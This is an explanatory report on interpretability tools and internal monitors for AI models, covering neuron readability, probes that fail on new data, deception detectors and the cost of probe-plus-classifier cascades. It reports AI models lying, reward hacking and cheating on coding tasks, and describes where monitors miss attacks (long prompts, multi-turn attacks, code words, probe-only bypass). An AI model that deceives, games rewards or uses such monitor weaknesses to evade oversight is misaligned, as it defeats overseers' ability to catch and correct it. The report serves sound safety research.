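Finding a planted behaviour with a tool shows that the tool can lead people to a real cause, but some of the explanations they read on the way may still have been false, since one lucky clue may be enough. An exercise should also include some models with nothing planted in them, because otherwise a tool that makes every model look suspicious could do well.

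### Neurons or features

Researchers also disagree about what they should be explaining. The obvious unit is the neuron, a component of the MLP that computes one number, its activation. It then multiplies a fixed list of numbers by this activation and adds the result to the residual stream:

neuron's contribution = a × w

Here a is the neuron's activation and w is its fixed list. The activation can be positive or negative, so a neuron can push the model in two opposite directions, which researchers call its poles.

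Anthropic (2023) argued that neurons are not a natural unit for human understanding, because many of them respond to seemingly unrelated inputs. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons represents unrelated concepts in the same neuron. Researchers turned to SAEs to separate these concepts. If neurons are readable after all, an auditor could study them directly instead of depending on an SAE that may come out differently if retrained.

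In his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that the field misread its main evidence. He had helped produce some of that evidence, including a well-known neuron in the image model InceptionV1 that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks the neuron detects V shapes. According to Head Topics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions*, pool-table corners and the pointed fronts of bullet trains also activate it, while round shapes inhibit it.

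He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100% of those in the new version were. He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. The smaller networks had broader neurons, such as one for all cars where a larger network had several for particular kinds. Superposition predicts instead that a smaller network will mix more unrelated things together.

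For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He explains most apparent mixtures as jobs that grew from a single starting point. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

He warns against taking the percentages too precisely, because they depend on how weak an activation must be to be ignored and on what counts as one thing. For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Someone who counted the weak responses could reasonably say that it responds to three things.

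In 2023, Cammarata's project at OpenAI found only 1.7% of neurons interpretable, but as thezvi points out, that figure and the newer one don't measure the same thing. The older figure counts neurons in GPT-2 XL for which a short explanation by GPT-4 captured more than half the variation in activation, which was 5,203 of the model's 307,200 neurons. The newer figure counts neuron poles with one main function. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata has since returned to GPT-2 XL and now thinks about 70% of a random sample of 500 neurons have one main meaning. Much of the rise therefore seems to come from better tools and a different definition, not from newer models being easier to read.

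Other counts differ because they measure different things. *NeuronScope* (2026) describes a method that groups the passages activating a neuron by meaning. Before refinement, it found about five groups per neuron in one layer of Llama 3.1 8B. Shone and Dunlap looked at what a neuron adds to the model's output, and found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. One neuron fired for two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John, and in both cases it added "John" to the output. An automated description based on the neuron's inputs didn't mention the name.

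In Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, Tigges and colleagues group a neuron's activity by its causes and effects within the network. Most neurons had only one group, or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some mixed unrelated things. The model's predictions also depended mostly on strong activations. When the researchers removed the weakest 92.2% of activations, prediction loss rose by only 2.9%. But an average over ordinary text could hide the kind of behaviour a safety auditor may be looking for, one that is rare and depends on weak activations.

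Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the essay interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. He thinks it defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of its examples still look like mixtures. The objection has some force, because a general enough description can cover almost any two things. The best defence is a description that predicts new cases, including near misses. One advantage of the V-shape account is that it also predicts what the neuron shouldn't respond to, such as round shapes.

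Some of the warmest praise came from OpenAI employees, one of whom thought the essay might come to be seen as a major moment in scientific history. *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, published by The Information, reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership. The praise may still be sincere, but Shone and Dunlap, who worked in an Anthropic research programme, provide more useful outside support. They agree that neurons are easier to read than earlier work assumed, but their claims are narrower.

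Nanda's other objection would apply even if every neuron had one clear meaning. Hindustan Times reports his worry that researchers may understand some of what a neuron does without being able to guarantee that their understanding is complete. In his example, a neuron that detects pointed things and another that detects socks might contribute to a scheme for world domination when they fire together. Both labels could pass every test of a single neuron, and an auditor who read them would still miss the scheme.

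## Does a high test score carry over to real use?

Tools that raise alarms can also pass their tests and then mislead their users. A probe may have learned a surface cue that happened to accompany the property it is supposed to detect in its training examples, or its test cases may resemble its training data more closely than real traffic will. Even a perfect score means little if the labels don't capture that property.

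### Surface cues

In 2026, a developer posted an informal audit of a probe on an online forum, without peer review. The probe was meant to detect whether a model believed it was being monitored, and it separated monitored from unmonitored conversations perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00. But a single tag in the prompt distinguished the two. When the developer removed the tag, the AUROC fell to 0.50, no better than guessing. Removing random text of the same length made little difference.

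The developer concluded that the probe had detected the tag rather than the model's beliefs. That may be right, but the drop alone doesn't prove it. The tag was apparently also how the model could tell that someone was monitoring it, so a probe that did detect beliefs would have fallen to 0.50 too. A better test would be to tell the model about the monitoring in different words and check whether the probe still worked.

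*False Sense of Security* (2025), by Wang, Wei and colleagues, provides stronger evidence of the same fault. They built probes to detect harmful requests in seven open models, training each probe on one collection of harmful prompts and one of ordinary prompts. The probes were right more than 98% of the time on new examples from the same collections, but they caught between 0 and 43% of the harmful prompts in two other collections.

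A classifier that only counted words and short phrases was right 84 to 100% of the time on the original kind of test. That test was therefore too easy to show whether the probes relied on vocabulary or had learned something more.

Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt while keeping its form, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Next, they had it reword these harmless versions. For one collection of harmful prompts, AdvBench, the probes flagged:

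| Model | Harmful prompts | Harmless versions, same phrasing | Harmless versions, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 99.0% | 75.6% | 17.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.5% | 79.4% | 4.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 99.5% | 73.6% | 0.2% |

The requests in the last two columns are equally harmless, so the probes must have been responding largely to the phrasing. Individual words mattered too, as the false positive rate was 40 to 80% on harmless prompts with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process (stop a running program).

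These probes had little chance to learn anything better than phrasing, because their training data contained no harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones. The Gemini and high-stakes teams each added difficult harmless examples or removed telltale ones, so their probes should depend less on phrasing. But no one could have foreseen the failure from the 98% accuracy alone.

*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that deception probes trained only on neutral pairs of examples similarly failed after trivial changes to the text. Adding four writing styles to the training data was enough for probes to work on styles they had not encountered. This is an easy fix for differences in style, but builders can only vary the cues they think of.

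### New kinds of prompt in the Gemini study

Removing a cue doesn't help if the test still resembles the training data in other ways, so Kramár and colleagues deliberately tested their cyberattack probes on data that differed from the training data.

The team trained mainly on short prompts. They list 1,928 attacks, 1,206 ordinary prompts and only 41 attacks spread over several messages, but leave out the innocent security questions that the paper says they also used. The ordinary prompts for training came from one Google service, and those for validation and testing came from another. The validation prompts, which the team used to set thresholds, excluded coding, while the test prompts were all about coding.

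Long prompts appeared only in the main test. The team made them by having Gemini recall related software projects and surrounding each request with code from those projects. The ordinary long prompts averaged over 900,000 tokens. In the attacks, the harmful request could come at the start, at the end or just before the last project. The team removed 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because they were based on requests in the training data, which a probe might have recognised.

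The team trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest weighted error on the validation data:

weighted error = Σ (weight × error rate) / Σ weights

The weights were 50 for false alarms on ordinary prompts, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on innocent security questions. With one dataset of each kind, a probe with error rates of 1%, 20% and 10% respectively would have a weighted error of (50 × 1 + 5 × 20 + 2 × 10) / 57, or only about 3%, even though it would miss a fifth of attacks.

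The team used the same formula to summarise the test results. They report a weighted error of 2.64% for the design they selected, which takes the maximum of attention-weighted rolling averages, but applying the formula to that design's nine published error rates gives about 4.2%. The individual error rates are therefore a better guide than the weighted error.

Leaving aside two sets of deliberately disguised attacks, the results for four of the probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash as a text monitor were:

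| Test prompts | In the probes' training data? | Mean linear | Moving average | Standard attention | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts, flagged | From another service | 1.05% | 1.01% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long ordinary prompts, flagged | No | 0.5% | 13.55% | 0.0% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Innocent security questions, flagged | Yes | 11.41% | 16.78% | 10.07% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
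| Innocent security conversations, flagged | Yes | 8.20% | 75.41% | 3.28% | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks, missed | Yes | 13.69% | 11.37% | 9.98% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks, missed | No | 99.13% | 1.73% | 87.88% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks over several messages, missed | Yes | 63.32% | 5.41% | 35.91% | 26.25% | 13.51% |

The mean linear probe and the standard attention probe appear to do only slightly worse than the selected probe on short attacks, but they are nearly useless on long ones. The selected probe missed half as many long attacks as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the counts are small enough that the difference could easily be due to chance. The published percentages fit a set of 231 prompts, which would mean that the probe missed 7 and Flash missed 14.

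### Why no probe did best on every test

The team fixed one threshold for each probe before the test. A new kind of prompt can raise or lower a probe's scores for harmful and harmless prompts alike. The moving-average probe keeps its highest score, so longer text tends to raise its result. It missed the fewest attacks over several messages of any method in the table, but it also flagged three-quarters of the innocent security conversations. Its low miss rate came mostly from flagging more conversations overall, rather than from distinguishing attacks from innocent conversations.

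The standard attention probe erred in the other direction. Long stretches of code diluted its scores, so it flagged none of the long ordinary prompts and missed most of the long attacks. With a lower threshold, it might have caught more of the attacks, but the validation data contained no long prompts, so the team could not tell from it that the threshold needed to change.

Text monitors show the same tradeoff between false alarms and missed attacks. Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged 6.71% of the innocent security questions, about half Flash's rate, but missed 16.01% of short attacks, nearly twice Flash's rate. Kramár and colleagues suspect that results vary so much partly because attack requests closely resemble legitimate security work.

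Every probe that kept false alarms on long ordinary prompts below 2% still missed more than a fifth of the attacks spread over several messages. These attacks begin innocently and become malicious gradually, and 41 training examples may have been too few for a probe to learn that pattern.

Most of these differences would not have shown up in a more conventional test. The team also compared its designs on 12 public datasets about subjects such as news and ethics, where the training and test examples came from the same source. The standard attention probe ranked at or near the top. Its failure on long prompts did not show because the datasets contained nothing like them.

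A summary score can hide the failure even when the test includes the right prompts. An earlier version of the study gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that weighting, the standard attention probe had a weighted error of 0.94%, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro and close to the selected design's 0.88%. But at the threshold chosen under that weighting, the probe missed 92.21% of long attacks.

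Validation scores were also a poor guide to which version of a probe would do best. Among the 100 standard attention probes, the one that did best on the validation data had a weighted test error of 3.5%, while another had 1.8%. The team could identify the better one only from the test results, which an operator doesn't have before deployment.

An attention probe trained on long prompts missed only 1.34% of long attacks, but training it cost 22 times as much because the activations for prompts of up to a million tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory. The selected design did almost as well when trained only on short prompts.

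Even this careful test probably overstates the selected probe's performance a little, because the team designed the probe knowing that long prompts were a problem and selected it after seeing the test results. The long prompts and conversations were also artificial. A user's own code and documents might affect the scores differently, as might changes that nobody thought to test.

### Lies, mistakes and role-play

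Security experts who read a prompt can usually agree on whether it asks for help with an attack. Lying is much harder to label because it depends on what the model believed when it made the statement. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, which the paper defines as systematically trying to make someone believe something false to achieve an outcome.

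The simplest alternative explanation for a false statement is that the model made a mistake. For example, a model may get an election result wrong because its training data ended before the vote. Researchers can partly rule this out by asking the same questions in a neutral setting and keeping only those the model answers correctly.

A model that knows the right answer may give a wrong one out of habit rather than to deceive. Smith and colleagues compare this to a dog that whines at the door when it doesn't need the toilet. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may only have learned that whining leads to the garden. We could test this by checking whether the dog changes its behaviour when the owner is clearly sceptical. A model trained to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably also following a habit, and Anthropic's sleeper agents may be too. A probe that detects this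 kind of habit may not detect a model that plans to deceive.

Role-play also often makes it hard to tell whether a model is being deceptive. One prompt in MASK, an honesty benchmark, casts the model as a secret service agent who must hide a security breach from the president. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured the president that everything was secure, which MASK would count as dishonest. But it also described the agent's posture and steady voice, as if writing fiction. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who was likely to have written such prompts, it often guessed an AI safety researcher. The model may have been playing a part without trying to deceive anyone.

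An answer that looks like a clear lie may not be an attempt to deceive. In an early version of one test, Gemma 3 27B was told that a correct answer would help the user make a biological weapon and was asked for only a letter from A to D. It often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it had done so deliberately. A model trying to mislead the user would probably not have added the explanation. Smith and colleagues think it was trying to refuse while still following the instruction to give a letter, but they acknowledge that it might have been trying to deceive and done it badly.

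A prompt may also change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini kept claiming to be Qwen under ordinary questioning, although strong contrary evidence could change its answer. Telling it to pretend to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. With the MASK prompts, an instruction to stop role-playing almost always made the model identify itself correctly again. If the first prompt did change Gemini's belief, its claim to be Qwen was false but honest, and a benchmark that labels the claim a lie would wrongly penalise a detector that classified it as honest.

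Researchers have several ways around these problems, but each has a weakness:

- They can look for statements the model knows to be false, whatever its intentions. They still have to establish what it believes.
- They can rely on written reasoning that states an intention to deceive. This treats all unwritten deception as honest, and unwritten deception is the main reason to use an internal monitor.
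- They can train a false belief or a secret into a model. They then have to check that the model really holds the belief, which is the original problem again.
- They can study agents, whose actions may contradict what they say. This is probably the most promising approach, but real incidents have many possible explanations.

Smith and colleagues argue that we can't yet test whether a deception detector works on strategic deception, so an alarm gives little justification for a costly step such as withdrawing a model. They don't claim that such detectors can't work. An organisation that only wants to prevent false statements to customers has an easier task, since it may not need to know why the model makes them.

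### Deception probes on new kinds of lie

Liars' Bench uses the broader idea of a known falsehood, counting a statement as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently says when it has no reason to lie. It contains 72,863 lies and honest replies from four open models, in seven datasets that cover different motives and subjects. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) tests probes on four of these datasets. In the first, the model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as whether it is human. In the second, it denies knowing a user's gender, which it was trained to keep secret. In the third, it picks a wrong answer to a question about biological or cyber threats after the prompt mentions a harmful purpose. In the fourth, it misrepresents what it knows, again in a harmful context.

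Researchers don't all define a lie the same way, even when they use the same data. For its main test, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if someone instructed the model to deceive and the model got wrong a statement it otherwise gets right. This rule excludes lies that nobody asked for, so the paper tests its probes on other kinds of lie separately. Two detectors with the same score may therefore have been tested against different definitions of a lie.

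*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) examines how well probes trained on one kind of lie detect another. The benchmark's standard probes are trained on the same statements produced under honest and deceptive instructions. At a threshold that flags 1% of replies to ordinary requests, these probes do little better than guessing on most of the datasets.

The hardest dataset contains replies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question, although it has shown elsewhere that it knows. The standard probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12 on these replies, so it usually gave honest replies higher deception scores than lies. A similar probe on the model's middle layer ranked the replies well but caught no lies at the same threshold.

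Surface cues make scores on this dataset hard to interpret. On Llama, 125 of the 139 lies deny knowledge, so a rule that only checks for a denial gets an AUROC of 0.916 without reading any activations. Al Zami and colleagues therefore also compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all worded "I do not know the answer." A text monitor given only this sentence cannot tell the lies from the honest replies. Even if it is also given the question, it needs information about whether this particular model can answer it. An internal monitor might do better, if the activations show whether the model knows the answer.

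The researchers tried two ways of building a detector without labelled lies. The first was to ask each model to play honest and deceptive characters and take the difference between the average activations. On three of the four models, this direction ranked lies across the benchmark better than probes trained on a single dataset. But when lies and honest denials had the same wording, the main versions of this direction did no better than random directions on Llama and Qwen, so the apparent success on that kind of lie came mostly from the wording.

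The second detector used 60 questions that the model could answer and 60 that nobody could, such as unrecorded details of real places. The researchers inserted the same denials after every question and took the difference between the two sets' average activations. On two models, this detector could tell lies from honest denials with the same wording. It barely did so on a third model and failed on the fourth. This is some evidence that activations can show whether a model knows an answer. However, a text classifier could tell the two sets of questions apart 95% of the time, so the detector may also have learned differences between the questions themselves.

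More varied training data helped here, as it had with writing styles. On Llama, probes trained on all but one dataset and tested on the one left out averaged an AUROC of about 0.92, excluding the denials of knowledge. But a high AUROC didn't make a detector usable as an alarm. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds to flag 1% of the honest answers in each dataset, none of the six detectors they tested caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

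How researchers get a model to lie can also determine what a probe detects. Many datasets use an instruction to deceive, and *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* found that probes trained on such data responded to the instruction whether or not the model carried it out. These probes might help an operator spot that a model has been told to deceive, but they can't show whether its answer is false.

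Models trained to lie have a different weakness. They often don't hold the belief they are supposed to be hiding, according to work by Cooney and colleagues that Al Zami and colleagues cite. On new models whose beliefs Cooney and colleagues had checked, detectors that read activations did much worse, while a monitor that read the models' written reasoning still did well. A detector's earlier score may therefore have come from statements that weren't really lies.

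*The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, from the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, is more optimistic about reading activations. It argues that sustained deception probably requires a model to represent the truth it is hiding. But it also says that internal tools may adapt to new data less well than text monitors, which start with a language model's broad knowledge. It adds that researchers need larger and more varied datasets to test this. Since FAR.AI is developing internal tools, it has little reason to exaggerate this weakness.

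### Probes for wrong answers

Factual errors are easier to label because a grader can check an answer without knowing what the model believed. In *Investigating Task-Specific Prompts and Sparse Autoencoders for Activation Monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) built probes to predict whether GPT-4o had answered a question correctly. They used SimpleQA, a set of factual questions that OpenAI chose to be difficult for that model.

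The researchers sampled five answers to each question, and another language model marked them against an answer key. They kept only questions where all five answers were right or all five were wrong, then chose 10,000 question-and-answer pairs, half with correct answers. No question appeared in both the training and test data, so a probe could not score well by memorizing which questions the model got wrong.

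Removing the questions with mixed results makes the labels more reliable but the test less realistic. A model that gives the right date three times out of five is probably guessing, and a user would especially want a warning about that answer. The even split between right and wrong answers is unrealistic too.

Across their tasks, which also included harmful content and film reviews, Tillman and Mossing found that asking the model was a reasonable method when they had no labelled examples. With enough training data, probes could do substantially better. They recommend combining the two by asking the model about the property, such as whether a passage contains violence, and using a probe to read the activations where the answer would begin. This needs fewer examples than an ordinary probe but requires running the model again, so it loses much of the saving in computation.

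They tested whether their probes carried over to other languages and formats, but only for harassment and violence, so their study doesn't show whether a probe trained on short trivia answers would catch errors elsewhere. Kramár and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.94 for an attention probe on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, but they again trained and tested it on the same dataset.

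Whether an answer is correct is also separate from whether the model had a basis for it. A model can guess a date correctly, and it can repeat a false statement from a document the user supplied. A law firm that wants to catch invented court cases would need examples labelled for whether the cited case exists and supports the argument. It couldn't use a probe's high score on SimpleQA to predict how well the probe would do on those examples.

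## What do internal monitors add in a live service, and at what cost?

If a probe's target were rare enough, most of its alarms would be false, even if it worked as well on real traffic as it had in testing. Test sets often contain similar numbers of harmful and harmless cases, while a live service may handle thousands of ordinary conversations for every dangerous one. Some providers deal with this by using the probe as a first check that takes little compute, then passing what it flags to a monitor that takes more.

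### A hundred harmful sessions in a million

Suppose a service handles a million sessions, 100 of them harmful. Its monitor catches 93% of the harmful ones and has a false positive rate of 5.5%. It raises 93 correct alarms and about 55,000 false ones, so roughly one alarm in 590 is real. In general:

share of alarms that are real = hc / (hc + (1 − h)f)

Here h is the share of sessions that are harmful, c is the share of those that the monitor catches, and f is the false positive rate. When h is tiny, raising c hardly changes the share of alarms that are real. Catching all 100 harmful sessions would add only seven correct alarms, and the 55,000 false ones would remain. For half the alarms to be real, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%.

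If a person spent five minutes on each alarm, checking them all would take about 4,600 hours. If a second monitor re-examined the flagged sessions, cleared 99% of the false alarms and kept all the real ones, 93 real alarms and 550 false ones would remain. About one in seven would then be real, and checking all of them would take 54 hours.

Both assumptions about the second monitor are generous. It never receives the seven harmful sessions that the first one missed, and it will miss some of those it does receive. If it caught 90% of them, the two monitors together would catch 84 out of 100, fewer than the first monitor alone. The harmless sessions that reach it also look the most like attacks, such as a toxicologist's questions about poisons. A text monitor that wrongly flags 1% of ordinary sessions might wrongly flag 5% of these, in which case only about one alarm in 31 would be real.

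### A probe followed by a text classifier

Engineers call this arrangement a cascade. Cunningham and colleagues built one for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in which their weapons probe first scores every exchange. If the score passes a threshold, a text classifier they trained from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads both the user's messages and the reply. It needs both because some attackers tell the model to use code words. A reply about "food flavorings" looks harmless without the prompt that made the phrase a code word for chemicals.

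The system then combines the two logits:

final score = 0.55 × probe's score + 0.45 × text classifier's score

Suppose the system stops any reply with a final score above zero. If the probe gives 2 and the text classifier gives −3, the final score is −0.25 and the reply continues. If the text classifier gives −2 instead, it is 0.2 and the reply stops. The text classifier can therefore clear an exchange that the probe flagged, but only by scoring it as clearly harmless.

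The researchers kept the probe's score in the final decision because the probe and the text classifier tend to make different mistakes. On a set of recorded attacks, the two agreed less than a pair of text classifiers did about which exchanges were most suspicious. Combining the probe with one text classifier also stopped more attacks than a more expensive pair of text classifiers. The researchers tuned each pair's weights on the same attacks they used to score it, which inflates the results for every pair, but weighting the probe and text classifier equally worked nearly as well.

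In December 2025, Anthropic ran the cascade on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month as a shadow deployment, a trial in which a system normally scores real traffic without acting on it. The probe passed about 5.5% of traffic to the text classifier, and the full cascade flagged 0.05% of queries. Out of a million queries, the probe would pass on 55,000 and the cascade would flag 500. The classifier therefore cleared about 99% of what it received, as in the invented example, but we can't tell from these figures whether any of the cleared queries were real attacks.

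### Where the savings came from

Cunningham and colleagues compared this system with three others. They set the cost of the oldest design, which used separate text classifiers for prompts and replies, at 100:

| System | Relative computing cost | Live queries flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Separate text classifiers for prompts and replies | 100 | 0.073% |
| One text classifier that reads whole exchanges | 150 | 0.038% |
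| Small text classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier combined with the probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The last system uses about 40 times less computation than the single exchange classifier, but only part of that reduction comes from the probe. Moving to a newer text classifier and running it more efficiently had already cut computation by a factor of three.

A text classifier is an expensive first stage because it has to read all traffic. In the third system, the small classifier cost about a third as much to run as the larger one for the same traffic, but the larger one read only about 10% of traffic. If running the larger classifier on all traffic would cost 100 units, the small one cost 33 and the larger one cost 10, so the first stage accounted for about 77% of the total. Replacing the small classifier with a probe removes nearly all of the 33 units.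 The probe also passes on only 5.5% of traffic, which reduces the larger classifier's cost from 10 units to 5.5. The total cost falls roughly eightfold, which matches the reported figures.

The total added computing is small compared with what the service already uses. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, a summary for general readers, estimates that the new system would add about 1% to the computing needed for Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original version. The provider also has to fit a new probe whenever it replaces the model, because each probe depends on the activations of one particular model.

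### Flag rates and false positive rates

The 0.05% is a flag rate, the share of all queries that the system flagged, whereas a false positive rate is the share of harmless queries flagged. If the system flagged 500 queries out of a million and 100 of them were real attacks, the other 400 would make the false positive rate 0.04%. If 450 were real attacks, it would be 0.005%. Anthropic's summary calls the 0.05% a refusal rate "on harmless queries", but the paper defines it as a share of all queries.

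When attacks are rare, the false positive rate can't be much higher than the flag rate, so 0.05% is a useful upper limit on how often the system would refuse a harmless query. The flag rate provides no information about the miss rate, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would have a flag rate of zero and miss every attack.

A rate per query can also make refusals seem rarer than they are for frequent users. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a refusal, someone who sent 1,000 queries would have a 39% chance of at least one. That chance would probably be higher for chemists and biologists, whose harmless requests the probe is more likely to flag.

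The size of the drop in refusals also depends heavily on the comparison. Anthropic's summary reports an 87% drop from the original system's rate of 0.38%. But Cunningham and colleagues' own version of the older design flagged only 0.073% of live queries, and compared with that the drop is about a third. The probe didn't reduce refusals, since the cascade of two text classifiers flagged fewer queries than the one with the probe. However, the system needed much less compute with the probe and, according to Anthropic's red-teaming, was harder to defeat.

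### Other ways to divide the work

Kramár and colleagues tested a cascade for cyberattack requests in which the probe can make the final decision. Prompts that score below a lower threshold pass, those that score above an upper threshold raise an alarm, and Gemini 2.5 Flash decides the rest. Moving the thresholds further apart sends more prompts to Flash, which raises the cost.

When Flash decided about 8% of cases, the cascade had a lower weighted error than either Flash or the probe alone. Kramár and colleagues also report that a cascade beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. These results probably come from different settings, since sending 8% of prompts to Flash should cost about a twelfth as much as sending all of them. The researchers warn that the error bars are wide, so the saving is better established than the improvement in accuracy. Both results come from test sets, not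 live traffic.

The two companies' error rates are not comparable. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a review of research papers from January 2026, notes that the Google monitor reads only prompts, while Anthropic's reads whole exchanges. It also describes cyberattacks as the harder subject, because every method Google tested still let known jailbreaks through more than 1% of the time.

Anthropic had compared several possible first stages in 2025. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, calculated the cost of a cascade as:

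total cost = cost of first stage + f × cost of second stage

Here f is the share of harmless prompts that the first stage passes on. Harmful prompts are so rare that they hardly affect the total cost. The second stage was a classifier as large as the main model, so its cost counts as 100%. One possible first stage was a probe that used a moving average. Another was a copy of the main model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, which reuses the activations from all the earlier layers. The researchers couldn't publish real costs for commercial reasons, so they used illustrative figures of 0.1% for the probe and 4.25% for the retrained layer. If each passed on 5% of harmless prompts, the total costs would be 5.1% and 9.25%.

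The retrained layer detected better than the probe. It performed about as well as a separate text classifier that cost 25% as much as the main model, while the probe's performance was between those of classifiers that cost 2% and 9% as much. Using either as a first stage cut the cost of monitoring more than tenfold with little loss of performance. The probe was the best choice when the budget was below 5% of the main model's cost.

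Some of these cascades slightly outperformed the large classifier used alone. This is possible because the first-stage probe can screen out harmless prompts that the large classifier would have wrongly flagged. But an attacker who finds a prompt that the probe scores as harmless doesn't have to get past the large classifier. The study didn't test attempts to defeat these particular monitors, so it can't show how much of the advantage would survive such attempts.

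### Personal data at Rakuten

Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, wanted to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents and filter them out before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* (2025) describes how it used a "sidecar", a smaller model that reads the same messages as the main one. The sidecar was the open model Llama 3.1 8B. Customers of closed models can also use this method.

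This works for personal data because a phone number is in the message whichever model reads it. It wouldn't work for detecting whether the main model was cheating or suspected it was being tested, because the sidecar's activations show only how the sidecar processed the text.

To protect privacy, the developers trained their probes on synthetic messages and tested them on real ones in English and Japanese. They compared ordinary probes with probes on the features of a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Each probe labeled every token as one of the four kinds of personal data or as none of them. The developers focused on recall, the share of personal details a method finds, because their main worry was missing some. The SAE probes lost less accuracy than the ordinary ones on moving from synthetic to real messages, and Rakuten deployed them.

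This result is unusual because most earlier work found that SAE features gave probes no advantage. Goodfire suggests several reasons, including the large difference between synthetic and real messages and the amount of Japanese text, which Llama handles less well than English. In a separate comparison on synthetic data, the SAE probes didn't beat ordinary probes when the text was all in English. A company whose users write only in English therefore has less reason to expect the same benefit.

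Goodfire's most striking comparisons favour its own tools. It reports an F1 score of 96% for the SAE probe and 51% for the same Llama model prompted with written instructions. F1 combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct, and is high only when both are high. However, only the probe had learned from labelled examples. Goodfire also calculates that the probe cost less than prompted models with similar accuracy, from 10 times less than GPT-5 Mini to 500 times less than Claude Opus 4.1.

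The fairer comparison was with DeBERTa, a much smaller text model that the developers had trained on the same task. It matched the SAE probe at finding the exact boundaries of each personal detail and did better at finding at least half of each one. Goodfire acknowledges that a trained text classifier is sometimes the better choice. But it argues that once a sidecar is running, a company can add a probe for something else at almost no extra cost and without disturbing the existing checks. This argument is good if the company has dozens of rules to enforce, but weak if it only wants to remove phone numbers.

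Customers can also monitor an agent's actions without reading its activations. According to Inc. Russia, Apollo Research launched Watcher in February 2026 to check each action a coding agent proposes before the agent carries it out. Watcher is also a cascade, in which a fast general filter sends suspicious actions to a more specialised check that can block them or refer them to a person for approval.

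### When bad behaviour is common

Alarms are much more likely to be correct when the target behaviour is common. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) reports signs of reward hacking in 50 to 96% of runs by three open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three sets of agent tasks. The monitor from the first example has a 93% catch rate and a 5.5% false positive rate. If half of all runs involved reward hacking, 94% of its alarms would be correct, and it would be useful without a second stage.

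However, Goodfire's definition is broad. Its examples include models that recognise an evaluation, reason about hidden tests or copy a solution from memory. An operator who wanted alarms only for falsified results would presumably find fewer real cases, and a larger share of the alarms would be false.

The developers built a detector from simple synthetic code examples, using the difference-in-means method. To check what it had learned, they looked for the internet text it scored highest. One passage described computers that manufacturers had designed to be fast only during speed tests. This suggests that the detector had learned something more general than particular words in code, although a few high-scoring passages can be as misleading here as they are for SAE features.

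Goodfire also claims that its probes catch cases that monitors of written reasoning miss. That is the main benefit a buyer would be paying for, but it is hard to prove, because when only the probe flags a run, someone still has to establish from other evidence that the model cheated. Goodfire sells a monitoring product that uses such probes, so a buyer should want that evidence from the buyer's own tasks.

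### Monitoring written reasoning at OpenAI

OpenAI's researchers began by proposing, in *CoT Monitoring*, to monitor a model's written reasoning, known as its chain of thought. They had found that agents discovered more complex ways to cheat as training continued, and they doubted that people could keep checking for this by hand.

By March 2026, GPT-5.4 Thinking had spent five months reviewing OpenAI's internal coding agents, according to Blockchain News' *OpenAI Deploys GPT-5.4 to Monitor AI Agents for Misalignment Risks*. Out of tens of millions of task records, it raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alarms, many of them from deliberate tests, and none at the highest severity. Wrongly flagging even 0.1% of records would have produced more than 10,000 alarms, so the monitor's false positive rate at moderate severity must have been very low. Like Anthropic's flag rate, the count doesn't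 measure how much the monitor missed.

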